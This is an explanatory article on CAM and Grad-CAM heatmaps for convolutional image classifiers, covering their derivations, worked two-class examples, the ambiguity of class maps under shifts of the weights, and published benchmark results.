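# Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM: locating the image regions behind a convolutional network's decision

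## What a class heatmap is and what it can be asked to show

A class heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the regions of an image that support one output of an image classifier, such as the output for "boat". Class activation mapping (CAM) and its generalization Grad-CAM compute such heatmaps for convolutional neural networks. Both methods work on networks trained with labels for whole images ("this picture contains a boat") and no information about where the boat is. People use the maps to find objects, check what a decision was based on, and look for the cause of an error.

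Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a preprint from December 2015. The published version (2016) appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR the following June. In October 2016, *Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), removed CAM's requirement of a particular network architecture. The paper also has a conference version (2017), from ICCV, and a journal version (2019), from the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, so Grad-CAM citations dated 2016, 2017 and 2019 refer to the same method.

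### From pixels to feature maps

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small grid of learned weights. The layer applies a filter to every patch of its input in turn: it multiplies the numbers in the patch by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A ReLU usually follows, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the two steps together as

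$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^\top x_{i,j},\; 0)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch centred at position $(i,j)$, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, and $f_{i,j,k}$ is the activation. The activations of filter $k$ at all positions form a grid, the feature map of channel $k$. A large value somewhere in the grid means that the pattern to which the filter responds is present at that place. The next layer takes all the feature maps as its input, and pooling layers in between shrink the grids, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

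Feature maps shrink as they pass through a convolutional network. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) uses a network with five convolutional layers. The first layer produces 96 feature maps of 55 × 55, the fifth produces 256 maps of 13 × 13, and a last pooling step reduces these to 6 × 6.

As the grids shrink, each activation depends on a larger part of the image, called its receptive field. In the same network, the architecture allows a receptive field 19 pixels wide after the first pooling layer and 195 pixels wide after the last. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the effective size was smaller and measured it. For each unit (a channel of a layer), they took the images that activated it most, made about 5,000 copies of each with a random 11 × 11 patch pasted over a different spot, and recorded where the patch changed the activation. After the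 last pooling layer, the effective width averaged about 72 pixels for a network trained on scenes and 70 for one trained on objects. So a late activation reflects a fairly local part of the image, and the grid preserves the image's rough layout.

Fully connected layers remove the link between individual values and places in the image. In the classical design, the last feature maps go into a layer where every output has a separate weight for every input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a weight matrix of 25,088 × 4,096 for this layer in VGG-11, a small member of a widely used family of networks. The 25,088 inputs are 512 feature maps of 7 × 7, laid out in a row. Each of the 4,096 outputs adds up contributions from every position in these maps. The outputs may still carry information about position in their joint pattern, but no single output corresponds to a place in the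 image, so they don't form a grid that could be laid over it.

This is why heatmap methods use the last convolutional layers. Early layers have fine grids, but their units respond mostly to simple features such as colours and lines. Units in later layers respond to objects and their parts, on a coarser grid. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between spatial detail and information about objects. In VGG networks, these layers have a 14 × 14 grid, with one value for each 16 × 16 block of pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The heatmap looks smooth only because software has enlarged these 196 values by interpolation, so its outline is not evidence of where an object ends.

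### The class score and its gradient

At its output the network computes one number for each class, the class score $S_c$ (also called the logit). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

CAM and Grad-CAM both explain a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose a network has two classes and gives "boat" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 3. The probability of "boat" is then 0.88. If the score for "car" drops to 1, the probability of "boat" rises to 0.98, even though the score for "boat" hasn't changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) had already run into this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to maximize one class. When they maximized the probability instead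 of the score, the images were much less clear.

The gradient of the score measures how strongly it responds to small changes. For an image $I_0$, Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score in the neighbourhood of that image by a linear function,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

so that $w$ contains one number for each pixel value. If that number is 0.5, raising the pixel value by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.05. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train the network, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. It can stop on the way and deliver the derivatives with respect to the activations in a feature map, and those are the ones that Grad-CAM uses. The approximation holds only close to the original image. By how much the score would fall if somebody painted the whole boat out is a different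 matter, and a gradient does not settle it.

### Coarse maps and pixel-level maps

A coarse map has the resolution of a late convolutional layer, while a pixel-level map has one value per input pixel. Pixel-level maps came first, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the earliest attempts to 2013.

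Three pixel-level methods recur in the literature on CAM. The plain gradient, from Simonyan and colleagues, colours each pixel by the absolute size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), projects an activation back through the layers to show which input patterns caused it. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues (2014), combines the two by discarding additional signals at every ReLU on the way back. Grün and colleagues found that it produced the sharpest pictures of the three.

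These pictures are sharp but not specific to a class. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation images for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly the same, and both show both animals in fine detail. The Grad-CAM map for each class covers the matching animal. They call a method with this property class-discriminative. Without it, a map may show which regions activated the network in general, but it cannot explain why the network scored one class above another.

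Zeiler and Fergus also used a much cruder method, occlusion. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed at each position. These changes, plotted by position, also form a heatmap. Occlusion needs no gradient and measures an effect on the output directly, but it requires a separate run of the network for every position of the square. The square's edges also add a new feature to the image, which can distort the measurement. Grün and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a patch of random pixels, which Zhou and colleagues had used in their study of receptive fields.

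### How matters stood in 2015

CAM combined existing ideas, the first of which was global average pooling, originally introduced to reduce overfitting. Lin and colleagues used it to replace fully connected layers, which have so many weights that they tend to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the training images. The last convolutional part of their network produces one feature map for each class. The network then averages each map over all positions and feeds the means straight into the softmax. The pooling step has no weights to learn. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this version had a test error of 10.41%, against 11.59% with a fully connected layer and 10.88% with a fully connected layer and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting.

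Near the end of the paper, Lin and colleagues look at the feature maps. In the map for the correct class, the strongest activations lie roughly where the object is, although the network was trained only on class labels. They suggest that this could be used for object detection. Their evidence is a set of example images, 32 pixels wide, judged by eye.

A year later Zhou and colleagues found something similar inside a network trained without object labels. It had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. For each unit, they showed paid workers the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked what the regions had in common. Many units in the later layers responded to one type of object. Of these, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. In the last pooling layer, 115 of the 256 units detected no object. The network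 had learned to detect objects that help it classify scenes. The number of scene types for which an object is the most informative was a much better predictor of which objects had units (a correlation of 0.84) than how often the object occurs in the images (0.54).

In *Is object localization for free?* (2015), first circulated as a technical report in June 2014, Oquab, Bottou and colleagues made location part of the training. Their network slides a window over the image, scores every class at each position, and takes the highest score for each class as the image's score for that class, a step called global max pooling. If an image is labelled as containing an aeroplane, training raises the score of the highest-scoring aeroplane window; if it contains none, training lowers that score. They tested whether the highest-scoring point for a class fell inside a hand-drawn box around an object of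 that class, with a tolerance of 18 pixels. On the Pascal VOC 2012 images, the network reached a mean average precision of 74.5 out of 100, compared with 50.9 for always guessing the centre of the image and 74.8 for R-CNN, a detector trained with boxes.

Image labels were about as good as boxes on that dataset for finding a point, but not for finding the extent of an object. When Oquab and colleagues extended the method to predict whole boxes and required an overlap of one half with the true box, the figure fell to 11.7. They attribute this partly to the network concentrating on a distinctive part of the object, such as the propeller of an aeroplane.

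CAM went back to averaging because max pooling counts only the position with the strongest response, so a network gains nothing from responding to the rest of the object. Under average pooling, every weak response on the object lowers the mean, and Zhou and colleagues argued that training would therefore favour responses to all of its distinctive parts. They credit the pooling layer to Lin and colleagues but claim as their own the observation that it allows accurate localization. That claim seems fair if the stress is on "accurate". Lin and colleagues saw the effect first, but Zhou and colleagues measured it on a large benchmark of photographs. They also gave a formula for networks in which feature maps and classes do not match one to one, which sums the maps using the classifier's weights for the class. Locating objects after training on image labels alone is called weakly supervised localization.

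### Three questions for one picture

Suppose a classifier has learned "boat" from photographs in which nearly every boat floats on open water. It gives a picture of a rowing boat on a lake a high score, mostly because of the water. What should a good heatmap for "boat" show?

If a network recognizes a boat by the water around it, what the heatmap should cover depends on what the user wants to know. To show where the boat is, the map should cover the hull, and it can be checked against a box drawn by a person. To show which region raised the score, it should cover the water, and it can be checked by altering the water, then the hull, and recomputing the score each time. A map on the hull would mislead a user who wants to know what raised the score, but it would look better to a casual viewer, who knows what a boat is but doesn't know what the network relied on.

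A third question is whether the map depends on what the network learned. A pixel-level map might trace the hull, the oars and the shoreline because these are the strong edges in the photograph. If so, replacing the learned weights with random ones would produce much the same map, and the map could not be evidence of what the network learned. Even a map that changes completely when the weights change can still highlight the wrong region.

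The boat is an invented case, but Oquab and colleagues documented a real one. On Microsoft COCO, a dataset of cluttered everyday scenes, their network was good at recognizing whether an image contained a baseball bat or a baseball glove (average precision of 78.4 and 86.2) but much worse at locating them. They attribute this to the baseball field, which is a strong sign of both. Forks, knives and spoons showed the same pattern. The two questions differ even more for scene classes, because a region can support "bedroom" but no box can be drawn around the bedroom. When Zhou and colleagues removed objects from photographs of bedrooms for as long as the network still classified them as "bedroom", the bed was among the things left in 87% of cases.

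The founding papers sometimes conflate these questions. Zhou and colleagues define a class activation map by the regions the network uses to identify a class, which concerns the second question, but they test it mainly against bounding boxes, which concern the first. Selvaraju and colleagues require a good visual explanation to be class-discriminative, by which they mean that it localizes the target category in the image. By that standard, the map on the hull is the better explanation even though the decision rested on the water. A short companion paper, *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016), names the missing property as faithfulness, the ability of a visualization to accurately explain the function the model has learned. It uses occlusion as the reference for faithfulness, because covering a region and recomputing the score tests the region's effect whether or not the object is in it.

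## Computing a class activation map in a network with global average pooling

CAM works on networks that compute class scores from the last feature maps in only two steps, an average over positions and a weighted sum. Both steps are linear, so the class score splits exactly into one contribution from each position in the feature maps. The class activation map shows each contribution at its position.

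### From the score to the map

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer, and let $Z$ be the number of positions, for example 196 on a 14 × 14 grid. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

A single fully connected layer turns these means into class scores. It has one learned weight $w^c_k$ for each channel and class, and a constant $b_c$ for each class, the bias:

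$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k + b_c$$

Inserting the first formula into the second and exchanging the two sums gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) + b_c, \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. Its mean, plus the bias, is the class score. The activations at a position raised the score if the map's value there is positive and lowered it if the value is negative. Enlarging $M_c$ to the size of the image and colouring it by value produces a heatmap.

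Zhou and colleagues write the same derivation with sums instead of means and set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on classification, so the values of their map add up to the score. The map looks the same either way, but summing a map made with weights from a network that averages gives a number $Z$ times too large. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) uses means and keeps the bias. The map does not include the bias because it is the same for every image and is not tied to any region.

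The weighted sum can also be computed before the average. A 1 × 1 convolution, whose filters cover a single position but all channels, computes the sum at every position, so its output is the class activation map. *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2018) obtains its maps this way during the forward pass, with no separate calculation afterwards. The original design of Lin and colleagues is similar and also has one feature map per class, but its layers end in a ReLU, so no position can lower a class's score.

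### An example with four positions

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. Channel 1 responds to pointed ears and finds them at the top left. Channel 2 responds to a collar and finds one along the bottom:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both means are 1. Let the weights for "cat" be (3, −1) and those for "dog" (−1, 2), with no bias. The score for "cat" is then 3 − 1 = 2 and the score for "dog" is −1 + 2 = 1, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. The maps are

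$$M_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their means are 8/4 = 2 and 4/4 = 1, which equal the scores. The ears add 3 to the score for "cat" and the collar subtracts 1.

### What the probabilities leave open

Now add 1 to every weight of both classes. The weights become (4, 0) for "cat" and (0, 3) for "dog", and the scores become 4 and 3. The probability of "cat" is still 0.73, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The same holds for any other image, since the change always adds the same amount, $F_1 + F_2$, to both scores. But the maps are different:

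$$M'_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M'_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 6 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first map the collar counts against "cat", and in the second it makes no difference. The two networks give identical probabilities for every image, so testing those probabilities cannot show which map is right.

Many programs set negative values to zero and scale the largest value to full colour, and the two "cat" maps would then look the same. Other shifts are visible. Oh and Noh analyse a shift in a single channel: add $\delta$ to that channel's weight in every class, and every class map gains $\delta$ times its feature map. If $\delta$ is 5 for the collar channel of the original network, the "cat" map becomes

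$$\begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the collar shows up at two thirds of full strength as evidence for a cat. Subtracting 4 from all the original weights has the opposite effect. No value in either map is then above zero, and the heatmaps come out blank. Oh and Noh call this sign collapse.

The difference between the two maps is the same in all four versions of the network:

$$M_{\text{cat}} - M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ -6 & -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

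Its mean is 1, the difference between the scores. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove the general result. One can add any matrix at all to the maps of all classes without changing the softmax output, whereas the differences between maps stay the same and determine the probabilities. In the notation used here, without a bias,

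$$P_c = \left(\sum_{c'} \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\big(M_c(i,j) - M_{c'}(i,j)\big)\Big)\right)^{-1}$$

They state it for HiResCAM, a later method that gives the same map as CAM, up to a constant factor, in a network of this design.

The class probabilities for a single image determine only the mean of each difference map, the map for class $c$ minus the map for class $d$, because $\log(P_c/P_d) = S_c - S_d$. With the feature maps and probabilities for enough varied images, one can also recover $w^c_k - w^d_k for every channel, and therefore the whole difference map. The individual class maps remain undetermined however many images one collects.

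An attacker can exploit this. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) took a trained VGG19 network and added the same term to all its class scores: ten times the summed activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer. The probabilities did not change, but the Grad-CAM maps, which like class activation maps are based on the scores before the softmax, moved to the top left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze". The paper shows only a few images, but adding the same term to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged for any image, so a check of the network's accuracy would not reveal the change.

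The effect seems to be small in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) compared ordinary Grad-CAM maps with maps for the class score minus the mean of all the other scores, which stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. They tested four networks on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With map values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference was below 0.001 for every network.

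This is probably a result of training. The usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradients with respect to one channel's weights sum to zero over all classes. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the average of these weights across classes, which normally starts close to zero. For a network of unknown origin, subtracting the average of all class maps from the map of interest is still an easy precaution, and Setpal and Liu do this in one version of their method.

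Subtracting the map of one strong rival class has a larger effect, because the resulting map shows what supports the class relative to that rival alone. When Piland and colleagues subtracted the highest competing score instead of the mean, the squared difference from ordinary Grad-CAM rose to about 0.09 on three networks and 0.03 on the fourth.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Their classifier weights are similar, so on a photograph of a grosbeak the maps for the two species are almost identical and both cover the blue body. Mapping the score difference $S_c - \gamma S_d$ instead moves the highlighted area to the wings. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary map. By default, the method uses $\gamma = 0.6$ and averages over the three most similar classes.

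To test the method, they masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values and measured how much further confidence in the target class fell than confidence in its closest rival. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the difference was 0.112, compared with 0.101 for Grad-CAM. This is a modest gain on a measure that suits the method very well, since both compare a class with its closest rival.

Oh and Noh propose removing this freedom entirely by training a second classifier on the same feature maps, with a separate sigmoid for each class. A sigmoid converts one score into a probability independently of the others, so a common shift would change its output. To compare the maps, they multiplied the image by the map and measured how far the network's confidence fell. With CAM on a ResNet-50 network, the average drop on the bird dataset improved from 44.2% to 13.9%, but on a dataset of car models with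 VGG-16, it worsened from 31.5% to 43.6%. A more basic objection is that the prediction still comes from the softmax classifier while the map describes the new one, and the two may rely on different regions.

### Rebuilding AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet

Two of the standard networks of 2015, AlexNet and VGG, ended in several fully connected layers, so the derivation did not apply to them. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt them, cutting AlexNet off after its fifth convolutional layer, which left a 13 × 13 grid, and VGG after its last convolutional layer, which left a 14 × 14 grid. The cut in VGG also removed a pooling layer. *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection* (Rosenfeld and Ullman, 2016) points out that keeping this layer would have reduced the grid to 7 × 7.

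GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling, but on a 7 × 7 grid, so Zhou and colleagues removed its last layers too, to get a 14 × 14 grid. They gave each of the three networks a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters of size 3 × 3, followed by global average pooling and a softmax classifier. They then continued training on the 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. Training from scratch gave similar results.

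The finer grid was worth some effort because each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, four times the area of a cell in a 14 × 14 map. Zhou and colleagues found that a finer last layer improved localization. The rebuilt GoogLeNet located objects better than the original, although it classified them less accurately, and they attributed the better localization to the grid. This is plausible, but the rebuilt network also had several layers removed and a new one added, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid.

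The changes reduce classification accuracy somewhat. The table gives the percentage error on the challenge's validation images. An image counts as a top-1 error if the highest-scoring class is wrong, and as a top-5 error if the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, rebuilt | Top-5, original | Top-5, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
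| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as 1–2% in most cases. This roughly matches the rise in top-5 error for VGG and GoogLeNet, but their top-1 errors rose by 2.2 and 3.1 points. AlexNet's top-1 error rose by 8.5 points, though adding two convolutional layers reversed most of that increase. This suggests that the increase came mainly from having too few layers left, and less from the pooling itself.

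Besides losing accuracy, the rebuilt network is a different classifier with different weights, and its maps explain only its own scores. A retrained version of a VGG network therefore can't show why the original misread an image, a problem Grad-CAM later solved. Many newer networks need no rebuilding because they already end in global average pooling and one linear layer. *Top-GAP* (2024) gives the example of EfficientNet-B0, whose last convolutional layer produces 1,280 feature maps of 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224 image. CAM applies to it directly, though the resulting map has only 49 values.

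### Average or maximum

The cat and dog example shows why averaging favours responses to the whole object. The collar channel has two activations of 2. If one of them dropped to zero, the mean would fall from 1 to 0.5, while the maximum would stay at 2. During training, average pooling gives every position an equal share of the gradient, while max pooling gives it all to the position with the strongest activation.

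Zhou and colleagues tested the argument by training the rebuilt GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. The top-1 classification error was nearly the same, 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling, but the network with average pooling was better at localization. Since these two networks differ only in the pooling, comparing them gives better evidence than the comparison between the two GoogLeNets. Averaging also makes the exchange of sums possible. With max pooling, one can still draw a weighted sum of the feature maps, but its mean is no longer the score.

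However, averaging rewards a useful response anywhere in the image. If water helps the network recognize boats, the mean rises when the network responds to more of the water. The argument therefore supports covering everything informative, whether or not it belongs to the object.

A second difficulty is that a map can exaggerate the importance of small regions. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) summarizes Bae, Noh and Kim's observation that a channel active in a small area has a small mean even if its peak is high, and that training often compensates with a larger weight. Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 at one of four positions and another has 4 at all four. Their means are 1 and 4, so the first needs four times the weight of the second to contribute equally to the score, say 4 against 1. In the map, the first then contributes 16 at its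 single position and the second 4 at each of its positions. The small region looks four times as important, although both channels added the same amount to the score. Because a map's colour shows the contribution per position, a large pale area can matter as much as a small bright one.

Some methods compromise between max and average pooling. *Viraliency* (2017) describes one that averages only the $N$ largest activations in each feature map. It is equivalent to max pooling when $N = 1$ and to average pooling when $N$ is the number of positions. Bae, Noh and Kim's remedy is to leave weak activations out of the average.

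### New classes without retraining the convolutions

The channel weights in the map formula don't have to come from the original classifier. Zhou and colleagues used the rebuilt GoogLeNet to compute 1,024 channel means for each image in a new dataset, then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on those means. The SVM also scores a class by a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights can replace $w^c_k$. This gives a map for a class on which the network was never trained, without changing the convolutional layers.

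"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" tested features from its network with global average pooling on eight datasets of scenes, objects and activities. Their accuracy ranged from 1.4 points below to 0.3 points above that of features from the original GoogLeNet. On photographs of 40 human actions, accuracy was 70.6%, against 72.0% for the original GoogLeNet and 54.9% for features from a fully connected layer of AlexNet. The example maps look sensible, highlighting the mop for "cleaning the floor" and the pan and bowl for "cooking".

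An SVM trained on the features classified the 200 bird species with 63.0% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues used the maps to crop each photograph to the bird and retrained the SVM, accuracy rose to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% using hand-drawn boxes. They also trained a text detector on 350 street photographs containing text, with outdoor scenes as negative examples, and the maps highlighted the lettering. They demonstrated this on selected images, without a separate test set.

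Rosenfeld and Ullman reused the rebuilt VGG in the same way and compared it with features from a fully connected layer of VGG-16. The averaged features were better on all four datasets, with 75.2% against 68.5% on human actions and 65.7% against 52.9% on birds. So averaging the feature maps did not make them less useful for other tasks, at least with a simple classifier on top.

They also noticed that the maps often highlighted an informative region even when the classification was wrong. The map for "texting message", for example, highlighted the hands whatever the person was doing. To measure this, they drew one square window from the map of the correct class and another from the map of the highest-scoring wrong class. On average, the two windows overlapped on 0.638 of the total area they covered. The figure depends on window size, since large windows overlap more easily, but the pattern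 matches that of the two blue birds.

Rosenfeld and Ullman used the overlap to improve classification. Their system zooms in on the highlighted region and classifies again, which raised accuracy on the actions from 75.2% to 77.1% when they combined the features from all steps. The overlap is a drawback for explanation, because a map that would look much the same for the wrong class does little to explain why the network chose the right one.

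### Which channels matter for a class

The classifier weights also connect channels, or units, with classes. Zhou and colleagues had shown earlier that many units in a scene network respond to one kind of object, but the fully connected layers made it hard to tell which classes each unit contributed to. With a single layer of weights, one can rank the units by their weight $w^c_k$ for a class and look at the images that activate the top few. In the rebuilt AlexNet, units for dog faces and body fur ranked high for "Lakeland terrier", and in a version trained on scenes, units for sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked high for "living room". Zhou and colleagues call these class-specific units and compare the network to a bag of words, in which each unit is a word and the combination determines the class.

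A unit contributes $w^c_k F_k$ to a particular decision, so even a unit with a high weight contributes nothing if $F_k$ is zero. As with the maps, adding the same constant to a channel's weight in every class can change the ranking without changing any probability. In the cat and dog network, adding 5 to the collar channel's weight in both classes changes the "cat" weights from (3, −1) to (3, 4), which makes the collar the top unit for "cat". Subtracting each channel's average weight over all classes before sorting removes this ambiguity. The "cat" weights are then (2, −1.5) in both versions, and the ears come first.

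## Computing Grad-CAM without changing the network

Grad-CAM computes a class heatmap for networks that have several layers between the last feature maps and the class score, such as an unmodified VGG. No single weight links a channel to a class in these networks, so Grad-CAM derives the channel weights from the gradient of the class score, without rebuilding or retraining the network.

### The procedure

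To make a map for one image and one class $c$, Selvaraju and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, normally the last, after its ReLU.
2. Choose the number to explain. For a classifier, this is the class score $S_c$ before the softmax.
3. Backpropagate from this number to the chosen layer, with the signal at the output set to 1 for class $c$ and to 0 for all other classes. This gives a derivative for every channel and position.
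4. Average the derivatives of each channel over all $Z$ positions. The result is the channel weight $\alpha^c_k$.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the products.
6. Apply a ReLU to the sum.
7. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and scale it for display.

Step 4 in symbols is

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

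and steps 5 and 6 are

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The whole calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which makes it orders of magnitude cheaper than occlusion.

### Where Grad-CAM and CAM coincide

If global average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, Grad-CAM gives the class activation map again, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. In such a network the score is

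$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

Each activation $A^k_{ij}$ appears in it once, with the factor $w^c_k/Z$, so

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

at every position. The average of equal numbers is that number, hence $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$. Inserting this into the formula for the map gives

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_c)$$

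where $M_c$ is the class activation map. The factor $1/Z$ disappears when a program scales the map for display. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call Grad-CAM a strict generalization of CAM. For networks that already end in this way, the gradient brings no new information at the last layer and is only a convenient way to read off the classifier's weights.

The cat and dog network, with its ear channel and its collar channel on a 2 × 2 grid, shows the correspondence in numbers. The classifier weights for "cat" are (3, −1) and there are four positions, so the channel weights are (0.75, −0.25). The weighted sum and the final map are

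$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the ReLU, the values add up to 2, the score for "cat". For "dog", the channel weights are (−0.25, 0.5), and the same steps give

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest value is 3 in one map and 1 in the other. If a program scales each map by its own maximum, both peaks get the same full colour, so a reader can't use the brightness of the heatmaps to compare the support for two classes.

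### "Partial linearization"

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers between the feature maps and the output. Backpropagation multiplies the weight matrices of these layers by the derivatives of their activation functions. For a ReLU, the derivative is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The product acts like a single linear layer made up of the connections that are active for this image. The layers before the feature maps stay nonlinear, since Grad-CAM uses the activations they produced.

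For a network built from linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the linear version is exact for small changes, as long as no unit switches on or off:

$$S_c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij} + \text{constant}$$

Grad-CAM simplifies further by replacing each channel's derivatives with their average. In VGG, the derivatives differ across positions because the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position. Averaging discards these differences, which can move the highlight to the wrong region.

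A small change to the cat and dog network shows what a nonlinear layer does to the weights. Suppose the score for "cat" comes from a hidden unit:

$$S_{\text{cat}} = 4\,\max\!\big(F_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}F_2,\;0\big)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the means of the ear and collar channels. In the original picture both means are 1, the score is 2, and the channel weights are (1, −0.5). Now take a picture with the same ears and a much larger collar, so that $F_2$ is 3. The hidden unit switches off, the score is zero, and so are all the derivatives. The Grad-CAM map for "cat" is blank although the ear channel is as active as before. CAM's weights are the same for every image, whereas Grad-CAM's weights describe how the score responds near one image.

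### Score or probability as the target

Starting the backward pass from the probability instead of the score gives a different map. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{c'} P_{c'}\frac{\partial S_{c'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

so each class's gradient has the average gradient of all classes subtracted from it, weighted by their probabilities. With two classes, this reduces to the gradient of $S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{dog}}$ times $P_{\text{cat}}P_{\text{dog}}$. In the original cat and dog network the factor is about 0.2 and the channel weights become (0.20, −0.15).

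This choice removes the ambiguity of class activation maps, because adding the same amount to every class's weight for a channel no longer affects the map. However, the map then shows why the network favors one class over others, such as "cat" over "dog", and mixes in the evidence for those other classes. The gradient also becomes tiny when the network is almost certain. Scaling the map for display compensates for this unless the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, which makes the map vanish. Anyone who publishes a map should therefore state which of the two targets it explains.

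### Which layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but the maps get worse at layers closer to the input. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that the deepest convolutional layer often gave the best-looking map. They attribute this to the smaller receptive fields of earlier layers. At an early layer, Grad-CAM also reduces the effect of many more nonlinear layers to one number per channel, which probably contributes to the decline.

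In a ResNet with 200 layers, the maps changed abruptly at the last downsampling step. The last convolutional layer and the other blocks with the same grid size gave maps on the correct animal, but maps from earlier blocks, which have a finer grid, failed to locate it. So moving to an earlier layer with more positions, the obvious way to get a sharper map, makes the map lose track of the object. This evidence consists of example images.

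### What happens when one step changes

Selvaraju and colleagues measured the effects of the other design choices. They drew a box from each map and counted an image as an error if the class was wrong or the box did not match the object. The table gives their results on the ImageNet validation images, using ten crops of each image.

| Variant | Top-1 localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |
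| Guided rule in the backward pass | 59.14 |
| Default Grad-CAM | 59.65 |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the average | 59.96 |
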